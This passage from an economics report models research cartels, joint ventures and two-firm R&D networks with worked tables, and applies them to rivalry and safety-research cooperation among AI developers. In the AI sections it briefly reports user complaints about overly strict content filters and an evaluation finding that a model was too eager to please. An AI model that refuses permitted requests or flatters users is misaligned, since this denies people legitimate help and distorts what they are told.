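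For research cartels, the grand coalition is stable among farsighted firms in markets of three or four firms, but among myopic firms it is stable only in some conditions. For research joint ventures, it is never stable among myopic firms, and it is stable among farsighted firms only in a market of four. The results also depend on how difficult the research is and how much of it leaks, and in some conditions myopic firms have no stable arrangement. Li and colleagues vary the firms' foresight and let them form alliances freely, so their results do not show what a right to refuse applicants would change. The results show that a prediction based on the admission rule alone can fail, because the same firms may stay together or split up depending on how far ahead they look.

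## How product-market rivalry limits the size of an alliance

Research that lowers a partner's costs or improves its product also helps the partner take sales from the firms that shared it. How many sales the partner takes depends on how easily customers can replace one product with another, which can be expressed as a number *g* between 0 and 1. When a rival sells one more unit, the price a firm can charge falls by *g* times as much as if the firm had sold that unit itself. A *g* of 0 means the firms sell in separate markets, and a *g* of 1 means their products are identical.

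Suppose one of ten competing firms finds a way to cut its costs, and its sales rise. If the other nine get the same saving, they expand too, which cancels part of the first firm's gain in sales. They cancel 90% of it when *g* is 1, 75% when *g* is 0.5 and 50% when *g* is 0.2. When *g* is 0 they cancel none of it, so the firm can share its discovery without losing sales.

### Adding substitution to the model of cost-saving associations

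Bloch's model in the previous section assumes identical products. The following extension to other values of *g* is this report's own calculation. The other assumptions stay the same, and the firms outside the first association form a second one.

The symbols *A*, *m*, *a* and *S* have the same meanings as before. If *q* is the firm's own output and *Q* is the output of all *n* firms, the firm's most profitable output satisfies

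(2 − *g*)*q* = *A* + *ma* − *gQ*.

Adding up this equation for all *n* firms gives *Q* = (*nA* + *mS*)/(2 + (*n* − 1)*g*). Putting that back into the equation gives

*q* = [(2 − *g*)*A* + *m*((2 + (*n* − 1)*g*)*a* − *gS*)] / [(2 − *g*)(2 + (*n* − 1)*g*)].

Profit is again the square of output. Membership affects only one part of this expression, which can serve as a score for each possible size:

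(2 + (*n* − 1)*g*)*a* − *gS*.

With two associations, *S* is *a*² + (*n* − *a*)². The slope of the score in *a* is then 2 + (3*n* − 1)*g* − 4*ga*, so the score peaks at

*a* = (3*n* − 1 + 2/*g*)/4.

The best size is the whole number nearest to the formula's value, up to a maximum of *n*. When *g* is 1, the formula becomes (3*n* + 1)/4, as in the previous section.

The members admit the last firm only if this does not lower their score. Its entry saves each member another *m*, which adds 2 + (*n* − 1)*g* to the score. But *S* rises from (*n* − 1)² + 1 to *n*², which subtracts 2(*n* − 1)*g*. The net change is 2 − (*n* − 1)*g*, so the whole industry joins when *g* is at most 2/(*n* − 1).

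For ten firms, the scores are as follows. They are comparable only within a column.

| Size of the first association | *g* = 1 | *g* = 0.5 | *g* = 0.3 | *g* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 19 | 16.5 | 15.5 | 15 |
| 8 | **20** | **18** | 17.2 | 16.8 |
| 9 | 17 | 17.5 | **17.7** | 17.8 |
| 10 | 10 | 15 | 17 | **18** |

The first association has eight members when *g* is above 0.4, nine when it is between about 0.22 and 0.4, and all ten when it is lower. In this model, rivalry determines whether the last one or two firms get in. Even firms with identical products form an association of eight. The condition for including everyone is stricter in larger industries because a newcomer has more rivals. The limit on *g* is 0.67 for four firms, 0.4 for six and 0.1 for 21.

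Weaker rivalry also makes it easier for an excluded firm to buy its way in. In the six-firm market of the previous section, no entry fee could work when *m* was $4. If *g* is 0.5 instead of 1, the five still prefer to keep the sixth firm out. But joining is now worth about $399 to that firm and costs the others about $73, so a fee could compensate them and still leave the sixth firm better off.

### When everyone joins but does less research

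In Bloch's model, rivalry leads members to refuse applicants. Katz showed that rivalry can also weaken an alliance that includes every firm. Katz's 1986 model adds a step to the usual three. Between deciding whether to join and choosing how much research to do, members agree how to divide the costs and how fully to share results. An industry-wide alliance always shares its results as fully as the technology allows, but rivalry affects how much research its members are willing to pay for.

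If the members sell in unrelated markets, sharing research makes it cheaper for each of them and has no drawback. At the other extreme, firms with identical products may undercut each other until the price equals their cost. A saving that they all share then goes entirely to customers, so no firm has a reason to pay for the research that produces it. Katz and Ordover likewise conclude that the more closely partners compete, the stronger their incentive to cut back on research.

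Katz found that industry-wide agreements are more likely to benefit society when they cover basic research rather than product development. The results of basic research tend to spread widely and may be useful in many products. Firms that compete closely today may later use them in different markets.

Cooperation can itself increase rivalry. Bourreau and Doğan (2009), in *Cooperation in Product Development and Process R&D Between Competitors*, point out that firms that develop a product together save money but end up with more similar products. In the formula, this raises *g*. The firms may therefore choose not to cooperate, or to develop only some components together.

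### Evidence from past alliances

Branstetter and Sakakibara (2002) tested these ideas in *When Do Research Consortia Work Well and Why?*, using data on about 145 of the research consortia that the Japanese government sponsored between 1980 and 1992. They measured success by counting patents in the technologies each consortium targeted, accounting for its budget and its members' earlier patents. They measured rivalry as the fraction of each firm's markets in which it met each of its partners, using market-share data on 591 narrowly defined products.

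Consortia whose members competed more with one another produced fewer patents. The estimated coefficient was −0.625, with a standard error of 0.315. By this estimate, a consortium with rivalry one standard deviation above average would produce about 10% fewer patents than an average one. Consortia whose members worked on more similar technologies produced more patents, with a coefficient of 0.950.

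The result for rivalry was less reliable than the result for technological similarity. Firms that join highly competitive consortia may differ from other firms, so Branstetter and Sakakibara also compared each firm's results across consortia. Rivalry had a statistically significant effect in one version of this test (−0.474) but not in another (−0.216). When they allowed for unmeasured differences between consortia as well, the estimate was −0.464, but too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Technological similarity remained significant in all these tests.

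In a smaller sample with survey data, the estimated effect of rivalry became positive but not statistically significant. Consortia that did more basic research performed clearly better, which is consistent with Katz's model.

The data may understate the harm from rivalry, because Japanese consortia often brought together firms that were not direct competitors. On average, a firm competed with a given partner in only about 17% of its markets. The study measured how well consortia worked after they formed, so it cannot show whether members turned rivals away.

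American evidence supports this. Adams and Link (2017), in *The Structure and Performance of U.S. Research Joint Ventures*, studied 142 ventures that began between 1991 and 2001 and involved 397 partner firms. A federal program paid half the costs. New products brought in far less than the projects had cost. Partners did research together but brought products to market separately, and many lost intellectual property to each other. Adams and Link blame this on partners often being potential competitors, and they expect ventures between suppliers and their customers to do better.

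Rivalry also varies from one pair of firms to another, which the formula does not account for. Axelrod, Mitchell, Thomas and colleagues (1995), in *Coalition Formation in Standard-Setting Alliances*, studied nine computer companies that chose in 1988 between two groups promoting competing UNIX standards, one backed by AT&T and Sun and the other by IBM, DEC and Hewlett-Packard. The researchers assumed that a firm prefers a large alliance but wants to avoid its rivals, especially close ones. They looked for divisions of the nine companies in which none would gain by switching sides, and one of these put most of the companies in the group they actually chose. But this was a single episode, and a company choosing a standard has a reason to want a large alliance that a company sharing private research may not have.

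### How closely AI models compete

For AI companies, *g* can be interpreted by where a company's customers would go if it raised its price. In the ten-firm model, when *g* is 0.22, competitors pick up 72% of the lost sales and the other 28% leave the market. When *g* is 0.4, competitors pick up 86%. All ten firms would therefore join the alliance only if a fairly large share of lost customers stopped buying from anyone.

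Much of the evidence on how customers choose comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can buy access to AI models from many companies and switch between them by changing one line of text. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) tracks sales there from February 2024 to October 2026. A typical frontier model's share of revenue halved within twelve weeks of its launch period and fell by 96% within a year. Newer models from other companies took about four-fifths of the lost share, or two-thirds under a different definition of the frontier. Price cuts accounted for almost none of the loss.

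The four-fifths figure measures something different from the percentages in the ten-firm example. Market shares add up to 100%, so any share that one model loses must go to another. Revenue on OpenRouter grew about twelvefold during a typical frontier model's first year, while revenue for frontier models still on sale after a year was only about 8% lower. Competitors captured most of the growth that these models might otherwise have had, but the figures do not measure how many customers would have stopped buying if one company had raised its price.

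The speed of decline also varied by use. A frontier model's share halved in about nine weeks in programming and seven months in role-play, and did not decline in translation. The AI industry may therefore have no single value of *g*. Two developers could be close rivals in programming but compete much less for other customers.

An earlier study, Fradkin's *Demand for LLMs* (2025), found less substitution between companies after three model releases on OpenRouter in early 2025. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet drew customers mainly from its predecessor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no obvious effect on competitors. Two of Google's Gemini models gained users without visibly reducing the use of other models. However, Fradkin's data cover only three months, and in a fast-growing market a competitor can lose potential customers without its sales falling.

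Customers consider more than price when they choose a model. According to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), models whose developers keep the weights private handled about 80% of the text processed on OpenRouter between May and September 2025, even though they cost around six times as much as open-weight models, which performed about 90% as well. *State of AI* (2026), another study of OpenRouter, found that a 10% lower price was associated with only 0.5–0.7% more use. But that figure compares different models, and cheaper models are often weaker, so it does not show what would happen if one company cut its price.

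A competitor can also lower a company's profits without taking its customers. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) cites industry reports that the Chinese developer DeepSeek has set the benchmark for prices in China since early 2025, even for customers who never switched to DeepSeek.

Many people use several AI products. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026) surveyed users in late 2025, mostly through online technology communities. Of the 170 who gave complete answers about the products they used, 82.4% had used at least two in the previous six months, and the average number used was 2.83. Awan and colleagues conclude that users treat these products as interchangeable, but the survey also found that people chose each product for different reasons. Someone who uses one assistant for code and another for writing may see them as quite different.

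How easily a customer can switch providers depends partly on timing. *Measuring and Charging for Retained Context in Long-Context LLM Services* (2026) measured the cost of moving a long conversation between two inexpensive Chinese models. When the old provider had stored the text, it charged a low rate to reuse it, and the new provider's standard price for the same text was about 28 times that rate. But if the old provider had not stored the text, moving a conversation of 100,000 tokens (word fragments) was about 44% cheaper than sending it to the old provider again. Customers therefore have a reason to stay with a provider during a long task, but less reason once it is finished.

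Companies may also keep a model because they have already tested it and built software around it. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) suggests this as one reason some older open-weight models remain in use after better ones appear. Zhang and colleagues likewise expect large businesses with such systems to switch more slowly than OpenRouter's customers. Their data also leave out the developers' own consumer apps.

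None of these studies measures *g*, but it is probably above 0.4 for programmers who buy through OpenRouter, because most of them would probably switch to another model if one became more expensive, rather than give up AI assistance. For large businesses *g* may be lower, at least in the short run. If ten similar developers pooled private research that made their models better at programming, the formula would predict an alliance of about eight. If there were only four, all of them might join, since the limit on *g* would be 0.67.

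### Research that prevents harm to everyone

The formula applies to research that helps a company sell more or produce at lower cost. Some AI safety research has a different purpose. For example, a better way to stop models from helping someone build a biological weapon might win few customers. But if one company's model contributed to an attack, every developer could face new restrictions and lose public trust. Members would therefore benefit when a competitor used their results.

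Lower expected losses from accidents can outweigh the members' motive to exclude a rival. In the six-firm market with *m* at $4, admitting the sixth firm costs each existing member about $57 when the products are identical and about $15 when *g* is 0.5. The sixth firm might also gain safety methods that it would otherwise lack. The members would admit it if this reduced each member's expected loss from accidents by more than that cost. If the alliance shared only safety research that had no effect on sales, members would have no competitive reason to refuse anyone. The main obstacle would then be free-riding, especially if they published their results.

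Some research can both reduce harm and attract customers. The most common complaints in Awan and colleagues' survey were about false statements by AI models and overly strict content filters. A method that made a model more truthful, or better at telling dangerous requests from harmless ones, could do both. Developers might therefore keep it from their closest rivals even if they called it safety research.

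Rivalry has a different effect on a pacing agreement, in which developers agree to limit how fast AI capabilities advance. Katz and Ordover note that firms cooperating to slow technological progress would want the broadest possible membership. A developer outside the agreement could keep improving its models and take customers from members that had slowed down. The more closely the models compete, the more customers it could take. Strong rivalry therefore gives members a reason to keep a competitor out of a research pool but to bring it into a pacing agreement. It also gives that competitor more to gain by staying outside the agreement.

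## Networks of two-firm research partnerships

In the late 1980s and 1990s, Bayer had research partnerships with two other drug companies, Bristol-Myers and Hoechst, which had no partnership with each other. Goyal and Joshi (2000), in *Networks of Collaboration in Oligopoly*, cite this case because the usual models of alliances cannot describe it. Those models place each firm in a single group whose members all share with one another. Goyal and Joshi instead let any two firms sign their own contract, called a *link*, and a firm does not need its partners' permission to add another. Six firms can divide into separate alliances in 203 ways but can form 32,768 networks of links.

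Most of this work uses a test that Matthew Jackson and Asher Wolinsky published in 1996. A network has *pairwise stability* if no firm wants to cut a partnership, and no two unlinked firms both want to form one. The test reflects that one firm can end a contract alone, but both must agree to sign one. Like the cartel test, it considers only one small change at a time.

### Why pairs admit the sixth firm

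Suppose six firms sell identical products in a Cournot market, and each link lowers both partners' unit cost by *m*. Partners do not pass on what they learn. A saving of *m* raises a firm's own output by 6*m*/7 and lowers each rival's by *m*/7. When two firms link, each gains 6*m*/7 from its own saving and loses *m*/7 because of its partner's, so its output rises by 5*m*/7. The two savings together lower the output of each of the other four firms by 2*m*/7.

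Two unlinked firms therefore gain by linking, whatever links the others have, and a firm that cuts a link always loses. If links are free, the only stable network is the complete one, in which all 15 pairs have a contract. Goyal and Joshi show that the same holds for any industry of at least three firms, and when products differ. Their main exception is an industry where firms with identical products undercut each other on price. Only a firm with costs below everyone else's then makes a profit, so if links cost even a little, no firm forms one.

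This seems to contradict Bloch's model, where five firms shut out the sixth. The table below shows what happens if those five have all linked with one another and then each deal with the sixth separately. It uses the $120 market from earlier sections, with *m* at $2.

| Members linked with the sixth firm | Profit of a member linked with it | Profit of a member not linked with it | Profit of the sixth firm |
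|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | $229 | $51 |
| 1 | $275 | $212 | $73 |
| 2 | $256 | $196 | $100 |
| 3 | $238 | $180 | $131 |
| 4 | $221 | $165 | $165 |
| 5 | $204 | – | $204 |

The first member to link with the sixth firm raises its profit from $229 to $275. The second then raises its own from $212 to $256, and so on until the fifth, whose profit rises from $165 to $204. Each member gains from its own link, but once all five have linked, each earns $204 instead of $229.

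A bloc that votes on admission decides on all five links together. Each member would gain 5*m*/7 in output from its own link with the newcomer and lose 8*m*/7 from the other four members' links, so it votes no. When firms sign separate contracts, the members that lose from a link have no say in it. They could recover their veto by adding a clause to their own contracts that forbids dealing with the sixth firm.

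### When firms also choose how much research to do

In the example above, a link always brings the same saving. In *R&D Networks*, Goyal and Moraga-Gonzalez (2001) let the saving depend on how much research each firm chooses to do after it has picked its partners. According to the restatement of this model in *Linking R&D Spillovers to Market Structure and Its Impact on Equilibrium Results* (Alghamdi, 2020), a firm's unit cost falls by the full amount of its own and its partners' research, plus a fraction, called the spillover, of the research done by firms it has no link with. If the spillover is close to 1, a firm learns little more from a link than it would have learned without one.

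The equations are simplest when nothing reaches unlinked firms. Heydari, Kanik and Montoya-Blandón (2025), in *The R&D Productivity Puzzle*, set them out in a version that also covers firms of unequal ability, which the next section discusses. For equal firms, suppose that lowering unit cost by *e* dollars requires research costing *φe*² dollars. If each of *n* firms has *k* partners, a firm that saves another dollar a unit raises its output by only (*n* − *k*)/(*n* + 1), because *k* of its rivals get the same saving. Solving for the amount of research that maximizes profit gives

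*e* = *A*(*n* − *k*)/[*φ*(*n* + 1)² − (*n* − *k*)(*k* + 1)],

where *A*, as before, is the highest price minus the initial unit cost. The table applies this to six firms in the same market, with *A* at $90 and *φ* at 2.

| Partners per firm | Saving from a firm's own research | Total fall in its unit cost | Price | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $5.87 | $5.87 | $37.83 | $119 |
| 1 | $5.11 | $10.23 | $34.09 | $153 |
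| 2 | $4.19 | $12.56 | $32.09 | $180 |
| 3 | $3.14 | $12.56 | $32.09 | $195 |
| 4 | $2.05 | $10.23 | $34.09 | $197 |
| 5 | $0.98 | $5.87 | $37.83 | $186 |

A firm with five partners does one-sixth as much research as a firm with none. It also receives five other firms' results, so its unit cost is the same as it would be without collaboration. Customers pay the same price in both cases. The firms earn more in the complete network only because they spend less on research.

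Customers do best when each firm has two or three partners, and the firms do best with four. But the firms will keep forming links, because when each of the six has four partners, two unlinked firms can each raise their profit from $197 to $234 by linking, which costs each of the other four about $23. Once every firm is linked to every other, none wants to cut a link, since that would lower both partners' profits from $186 to $154. Goyal and Moraga-Gonzalez conclude that competing firms may have excessive incentives to form links.

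The result is different when firms sell in separate markets. A firm then loses no sales by sharing its research, and the results it receives from partners let it sell more, which makes a further saving more valuable. If each of the six firms has the same $120 demand to itself and *φ* is 8, the saving from a firm's own research rises from $2.90 with no partners to $3.46 with five, and the total reduction in its unit cost grows from $2.90 to $20.77. The complete network is stable and is best for both the firms and their customers.

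This model does not account for how close firms are to each other in the network. Six firms with two partners each could form a ring or two separate groups of three, and the model gives the same figures for both. *The Effects of Connectivity, Proximity and Market Structure on R&D Networks* points out that six is the smallest number of firms for which this happens. It lets leakage depend on the paths between firms, and gets different results for research, profits and welfare.

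In an industry of three firms, the complete network is stable at any level of spillover, according to the summary of Goyal and Moraga-Gonzalez's results in Petrakis and Tsakas (2016), *The Effect of Entry on R&D Networks*. Under some conditions, a network in which two firms link and leave out the third is also stable. In the working version of their paper, Goyal and Moraga-Gonzalez (2000) note that a well-chosen partnership can even drive a rival out of the market.

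### When links cost money

Partners usually have to pay for joint projects, so Goyal and Joshi add a fixed cost for each link, which both partners pay. They also return to a fixed saving of *m*. A firm's first link is then worth less to it than its second. In the market with *m* at $2, the first link in the industry raises each partner's output from 12.9 to 14.3 units and its profit by $39. If one of them then links with another firm, its output rises by the same amount, but its profit rises by $43 because it now earns more on each unit.

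A firm that has found one partner worth the cost will want another. Any two firms that already have partners will therefore link with each other, and the industry ends up with one group in which every firm is linked to every other, and some firms with no links. Goyal and Joshi call this a "dominant group".

At most cost levels, several group sizes are stable, so the model does not predict a single size. Dawid and Hellmann (2012), in *The Evolution of R&D Networks*, select among them by modelling how a network changes over a long time. One pair of firms at a time reconsiders its link and makes whichever choice is immediately profitable, but firms occasionally make a mistake. If mistakes are very rare, the industry spends nearly all its time in the networks that are hardest to leave and easiest to reach by mistake, which economists call *stochastically stable*. The table shows both predictions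 for the six firms.

| Cost of a link to each partner | Group sizes that are stable in Goyal and Joshi's model | Group size in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| $20 | 6 | 6 |
| $25 | 5 or 6 | 6 |
| $30 | 4, 5 or 6 | 6 |
| $35 | 3, 4 or 5 | 4 or 5 |
| $37.50 | 2, 3 or 4 | 4 |
| $39 | 3, or no links | no links |
| $40 | no links | no links |

In the middle column, the smallest group that can survive shrinks from six firms to two as links become more expensive, and then grows to three. Goyal and Joshi found this odd pattern in general. It disappears under Dawid and Hellmann's method, where the long-run group never grows as links become more expensive and nearly always has only one possible size. This improvement depends on firms reconsidering one link at a time. Goyal and Joshi also let a firm cut all its links at once, and some of Dawid and Hellmann's long-run groups include firms that would gain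 by doing so.

Dawid and Hellmann's calculations suggest that firms form fewer links than would be best for society, whereas Goyal and Moraga-Gonzalez worry that firms form too many. They differ because Dawid and Hellmann assume that each link brings a fixed saving, which lowers the price, and firms ignore that benefit to customers. In Goyal and Moraga-Gonzalez's model, firms choose their own research budgets, so another link may lead them to do less research and leave customers worse off.

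In Goyal and Joshi's model, firms outside a dominant group refuse links with its members, rather than being excluded by them. Suppose that a link costs each partner $30 and five firms have formed a group. A link with a sixth firm would be worth $45 to a member but only $22 to the sixth firm, which sells too little to benefit much from lower unit costs. The member could persuade the sixth firm to accept by paying it between about $8 and $15.

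Such payments can produce very unequal networks among initially identical firms. One firm may become a hub that links with all the others, which have no links among themselves. If a link costs $38, the hub must pay each partner about $6. After these payments and the cost of its links, the hub earns $181, and each of the others earns $112. With no links, each of the six would have earned $165. The five accept the hub's offer because a firm that turned it down while the others accepted would also earn $112. They do not link with one another because a link would bring each of them only $36, less than the $38 cost.

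### Firms that pass on results or look ahead

The complete network also depends on partners not passing each other's results on to other firms. Mauleon, Sempere-Monerris and Vannetelbosch (2018), in *R&D Network Formation with Myopic and Farsighted Firms*, assume instead that knowledge travels freely along chains of links. A firm that links with any member of a group gets everything the group knows, as in Bloch's associations. Mauleon and colleagues find that the industry again splits in two, even though no group votes on admission.

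How the network splits into groups depends on the firms' foresight. With eight firms and free links, a firm's output is (*A* + *m*(9*a* − *S*))/9, as in Bloch's model, where *a* is the size of the firm's group and *S* is the sum of the squared group sizes. If the firms are in groups of six and two, each firm in the larger group produces (*A* + 14*m*)/9. A group needs only enough links to connect everyone, so some members have a single partner. If that partner cuts the link, the group shrinks to five and the output of each remaining member rises to (*A* + 15*m*)/9, so a short-sighted firm cuts the link.

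The firm at the end of the chain then joins the other two. This leaves groups of five and three, and the figure for the five falls to *A* + 11*m*. The five will not link with the three, because one group of eight would give everyone only *A* + 8*m*. A far-sighted firm expects this and keeps its partner. Short-sighted firms thus end up in two nearly equal groups, while far-sighted firms form one group with about three-quarters of the industry and another with the rest, as in Bloch's model.

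A single connected network is best for society in this model. Mauleon and colleagues show that it can survive if some participants accept every link that does not cause them a loss, as a university or public laboratory might. They compare their predictions with government-sponsored research consortia in nine Japanese regions between 2001 and 2007. Six regions had one large connected network, and three had two. In Kanto, the largest connected network included 547 of 686 participants. The comparison supports the predictions only loosely, since many of the participants were probably not competitors.

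Petrakis and Tsakas study far-sighted firms in a two-firm market that a third firm may enter. In their model, partners share part of their research and cannot end a partnership. If two of the three firms earn the most they can by partnering only with each other, that is the only outcome when firms are far-sighted. Pairwise stability predicts the complete network more often than foresight does. The threat of entry can also lead the two existing firms to form a partnership they would otherwise avoid, because the partnership keeps the newcomer out. It can instead lead them to delay a profitable partnership, because the newcomer would make a better partner.

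The five firms that dealt separately with a sixth faced a similar choice. The first to link with it gained $46 at once but ended up with $25 less than it started with. A far-sighted member would refuse to link only if it expected the others to refuse too, since a member that refuses alone earns just $165.

### Evidence from companies' partnerships

König, Liu and Zenou (2019), in another paper called *R&D Networks*, measured the two effects central to these models by combining records of research partnerships with companies' annual reports across several industries, regions and years. In their model, a company produces more when its research partners, whose research lowers its costs, produce more, and it produces less when its competitors produce more. The same company can be both a partner and a competitor.

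Successful companies may attract more partners, so simply comparing companies with many and few partners could mislead. König and colleagues therefore compared each company with itself over time and used changes in research tax incentives, which affect a company's research for reasons unrelated to its success. They also replaced the actual network with one predicted from characteristics that pairs of companies already had. Research partners raised a company's output and profit, while competitors lowered them, and both effects were statistically significant.

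König and colleagues then used these estimates to design research subsidies. Subsidizing every firm at the same rate would raise total welfare by up to 4%, but setting a separate rate for each firm could raise it by up to 80%. The firms that should receive the most were not always those with the largest market share, the most patents or the most central place in the network. These welfare gains are calculated from a model that takes the existing partnerships as given. Subsidies could also change who works with whom, which in Goyal and Moraga-Gonzalez's model affects how much research firms do. *Network Formation with Local Complements and Global Substitutes* develops a way to estimate firms' choices of partners and of how much research to do together, and applies it to mergers, subsidies and the exit of firms from research networks.

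OpenAI and Anthropic formed a research link in 2025, when each ran its own safety evaluations on the other's publicly available models. Each company relaxed some safeguards for the tests, and both published their findings that August. They did not need the consent of Google or any other competitor, as they might have in an alliance that votes. The exchange probably did little harm to either company's market position, because finding that a rival's model is too eager to please, for example, does not show how to build a better one. Outsiders could read most of the results, so the main benefit limited to the two companies was access to each other's models with fewer safeguards. Soon after the tests, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to its Claude models, saying that OpenAI staff had broken its terms of service, but it said it would still allow access for safety evaluations. The network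 models in this section allow two firms only one link, which they either keep or cut, whereas Anthropic ended one kind of access and kept another. Rivalry in coding tools therefore did not have to end the companies' cooperation on safety.

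## Leaders, followers and the choice of partners

When firms are equally good at research and links cost nothing, the models in the previous section predict that every firm will link with every other. Each partner then contributes as much to a link as it gains from it. In the model by Heydari and colleagues, firms differ in ability, and the network can split into groups of similar firms.

### What a strong firm gets from a weak partner

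Their model keeps the previous section's example, where firms chose how much research to do and unlinked firms learned nothing from each other, but lets some firms be more productive at research than others. Firm *i* still pays *φe*ᵢ² for a research effort of *e*ᵢ, but that effort now lowers its own unit cost, and that of each of its partners, by *θ*ᵢ*e*ᵢ instead of *e*ᵢ. The most productive firms have a *θ* of 1, and the others have a *θ* between 0 and 1. Because the cost of research rises with the square of effort, a firm with a *θ* of 0.5 pays four times as much as the most productive firms for the same reduction in unit cost.

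When every firm is linked to every other, firm *i*'s effort is

*e*ᵢ = *Aθ*ᵢ/[*φ*(*n* + 1)² − *T*],

where *A* and *n* have the same meanings as before and *T* is the sum of all the firms' squared *θ*s. All the firms receive the same results, so they have the same unit cost and sell the same amount. But a firm with a *θ* of 1 makes twice the effort of a firm with a *θ* of 0.5 and spends four times as much on research. It therefore earns less than its weaker partner.

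A strong firm that earns less than its partner has reason to drop it only if the strong firm would earn more without the link. The table covers four firms in the $120 market, with initial unit costs of $30 and *φ* at 4. Two firms are strong, two are weak, and all four are linked. The last two columns show how much profit a strong firm and a weak firm each gain from the link between them, if all the other links stay in place.

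| *θ* of the weak firms | Weak firms' cost for the same saving, relative to strong firms | Strong firm's gain | Weak firm's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | $36 | $36 |
| 0.7 | 2 | $12 | $42 |
| 0.5 | 4 | $1 | $44 |
| 0.4 | 6.25 | −$3 | $45 |
| 0.25 | 16 | −$8 | $46 |

The weak firm always gains. The strong firm gains only if *θ* is above about 0.49, which means that research costs the weak firm less than about 4.2 times what it costs the strong firm. Below that threshold, the weak partner's results are worth less to the strong firm than the sales it loses by sharing its own. With six firms, half of them strong, the threshold is about 0.38 when *φ* is about 6.9, the lowest value for which Heydari and colleagues guarantee a solution.

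They prove that a threshold exists for any mix of abilities, though it has no simple formula. In their simulations of 20 firms in randomly drawn networks, strong firms again gained more from links with more productive partners, and refused partners below a certain level of productivity. Weak firms always gained from linking with stronger ones.

### Clusters of similar firms

Heydari and colleagues then checked every possible network of two strong and two weak firms. If the gap in ability is small, only the complete network is stable. If the gap is large, the only stable network is two pairs, one of strong firms and one of weak firms. If the gap is in between, both networks are stable. In the example above, the complete network is stable when *θ* is at least 0.49, and the two pairs are stable when *θ* is at most about 0.60.

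A third network is also stable for some values. In it, one strong firm links with everyone and the other strong firm links only with that firm. Simulations with six firms produced similar networks, in which the firms at the centre were always strong and earned the most while doing the least research.

The next table compares the complete network with the two pairs when *θ* is 0.4.

| | All four linked | Strong with strong, weak with weak |
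|---|---|---|
| Saving from each strong firm's research | $0.92 | $3.24 |
| Saving from each weak firm's research | $0.15 | $0.38 |
| Price | $46.29 | $45.11 |
| Profit of a strong firm | $336 | $424 |
| Profit of a weak firm | $339 | $248 |

Each firm does more research in the pairs because fewer of its rivals share the results. Output is 1.6% higher, and the combined gains of firms and customers are about 2% higher, although the weak firms lose heavily. In the six-firm simulations too, the clusters were the best of the stable networks for society and the complete network was the worst.

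Better research by the weak firms can therefore leave customers worse off. If *θ* is 0.25, the firms form two pairs and the price is $45.27. If *θ* rises to 0.7, the weak firms' research costs about one-eighth as much, but all four firms link and the price rises to $45.79.

Clusters do not always have this advantage. In simulations with ten firms and a large gap in ability, society did best when a moderate share of the firms were strong. When very few or nearly all were strong, clusters did worse than random networks with the same number of links.

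### Partners with different skills

In this model, firms differ in how much research they can do for their money, but not in what they know. In *R&D networks with heterogenous firms*, Zirulia (2005) instead assumes that all firms are equally able but belong to two groups with different technical skills. A firm can use a larger fraction of a partner's research if the partner comes from the other group, because firms with the same skills tend to try the same things.

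With three firms, one of which has skills the other two lack, the complete network is stable unless the difference in skills is very large. But two firms with different skills can often do better by dropping the third. When Zirulia allowed firms to make such joint moves, this pair was the only stable outcome over a wide range of conditions. The firm left out was always one whose skills another firm could supply. So a difference in skills can lead two firms to form an alliance, although a difference in ability tends to discourage one.

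Firms report looking for partners with complementary skills. Zirulia cites a database of alliances formed in the 1980s. Complementary technology was a key motive for 35% of the alliances in biotechnology, 38% in software and 41% in industrial automation. However, the Japanese consortia that Branstetter and Sakakibara studied produced more patents when their members worked on similar technologies. One possible reason is that a firm needs some knowledge of a field to use a partner's results. Zirulia recognises this problem but assumes that avoiding duplicated work matters more.

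*Endogenous Technology Sharing in R&D Intensive Industries* (2010) models three firms that have different costs and do different but complementary research. Either all three form an alliance, or only the two most efficient do. Complementary research can therefore bring in the least efficient firm, but does not always do so.

### Paying the leader to cooperate

A follower can also offer the leader money. In the four-firm example with *θ* at 0.4, the link costs the strong firm $3 and is worth $45 to the weak one, so a payment between these amounts would preserve it. Payments would also break up the clusters. Starting from the two pairs, the first link between a strong and a weak firm would cost the strong firm about $16 and be worth about $72 to the weak one. Even a firm that contributed almost nothing could afford to pay for a link, much as a company pays for a licence. Zirulia expects payments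 to favor a firm with rare skills, since firms wanting to partner with it would bid against each other.

The two partners can both gain because they take sales from the other two firms. In a market with only two firms, there are no other firms to take sales from. *Strategic Choice of Partners* (Röller, Siebert and Tombak, 2000) analyses this case. Without a joint venture, the firm with lower costs does more research, and its cost advantage grows. A joint venture gives both firms the same saving, so the advantage does not change.

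For example, suppose the leader in the $120 market has a unit cost of $20 and the follower has one of $40. Working alone, the leader would cut its unit cost by $6 and the follower by $2. Together, they would each cut it by $4. Before research costs, the venture lowers the leader's profit from $1,878 to $1,708 and raises the follower's from $374 to $455. The follower gains $81, but the leader loses $169. The venture can still go ahead if it saves the firms enough on research, and the follower may offer to pay most of the research bill. Röller and colleagues show that when the initial gap is large enough, no division of the bill makes both firms better off.

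A similar limit applies in the four-firm example if the two strong firms decide together whether to admit the weak ones. When *θ* is 0.4, each strong firm loses $88 and each weak firm gains $91 in moving from two pairs to the complete network, so the weak firms can just afford to compensate the strong ones. When *θ* is 0.25, each strong firm loses $98 and each weak firm gains $97, so the weak firms' gains are too small to cover the strong firms' losses.

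### Do firms choose partners of their own size?

Röller and colleagues tested their theory on American joint ventures registered between 1988 and 1994 under the National Cooperative Research Act, which limits antitrust damages against registered ventures. Their sample had 174 ventures and 445 firms. They formed 20,942 pairs of firms, of which 502 had a venture together. For each pair they measured the difference in assets as a share of the larger firm's assets, adjusted for the number of members in the venture.

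A venture may change how much its members spend on research, and firms may consider this expected change when deciding whether to form one. Röller and colleagues therefore estimated the decision and the change in spending together, controlling for the firms' industries and other ventures. Firms of similar size were significantly more likely to be partners. The journal version, *Why Firms Form (or do not Form) RJVS* (Röller, Siebert and Tombak, 2007), again found that differences in size discouraged ventures, and that sharing costs was an important reason to form them.

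This evidence fits the theory but is indirect. Assets measure a firm's size, not its research ability. Large firms may also choose each other because both can afford large projects. Many of the partners were probably not rivals, since more than half of the ventures included a maker of industrial machinery, which often supplies other industries.

### The gaps among AI developers

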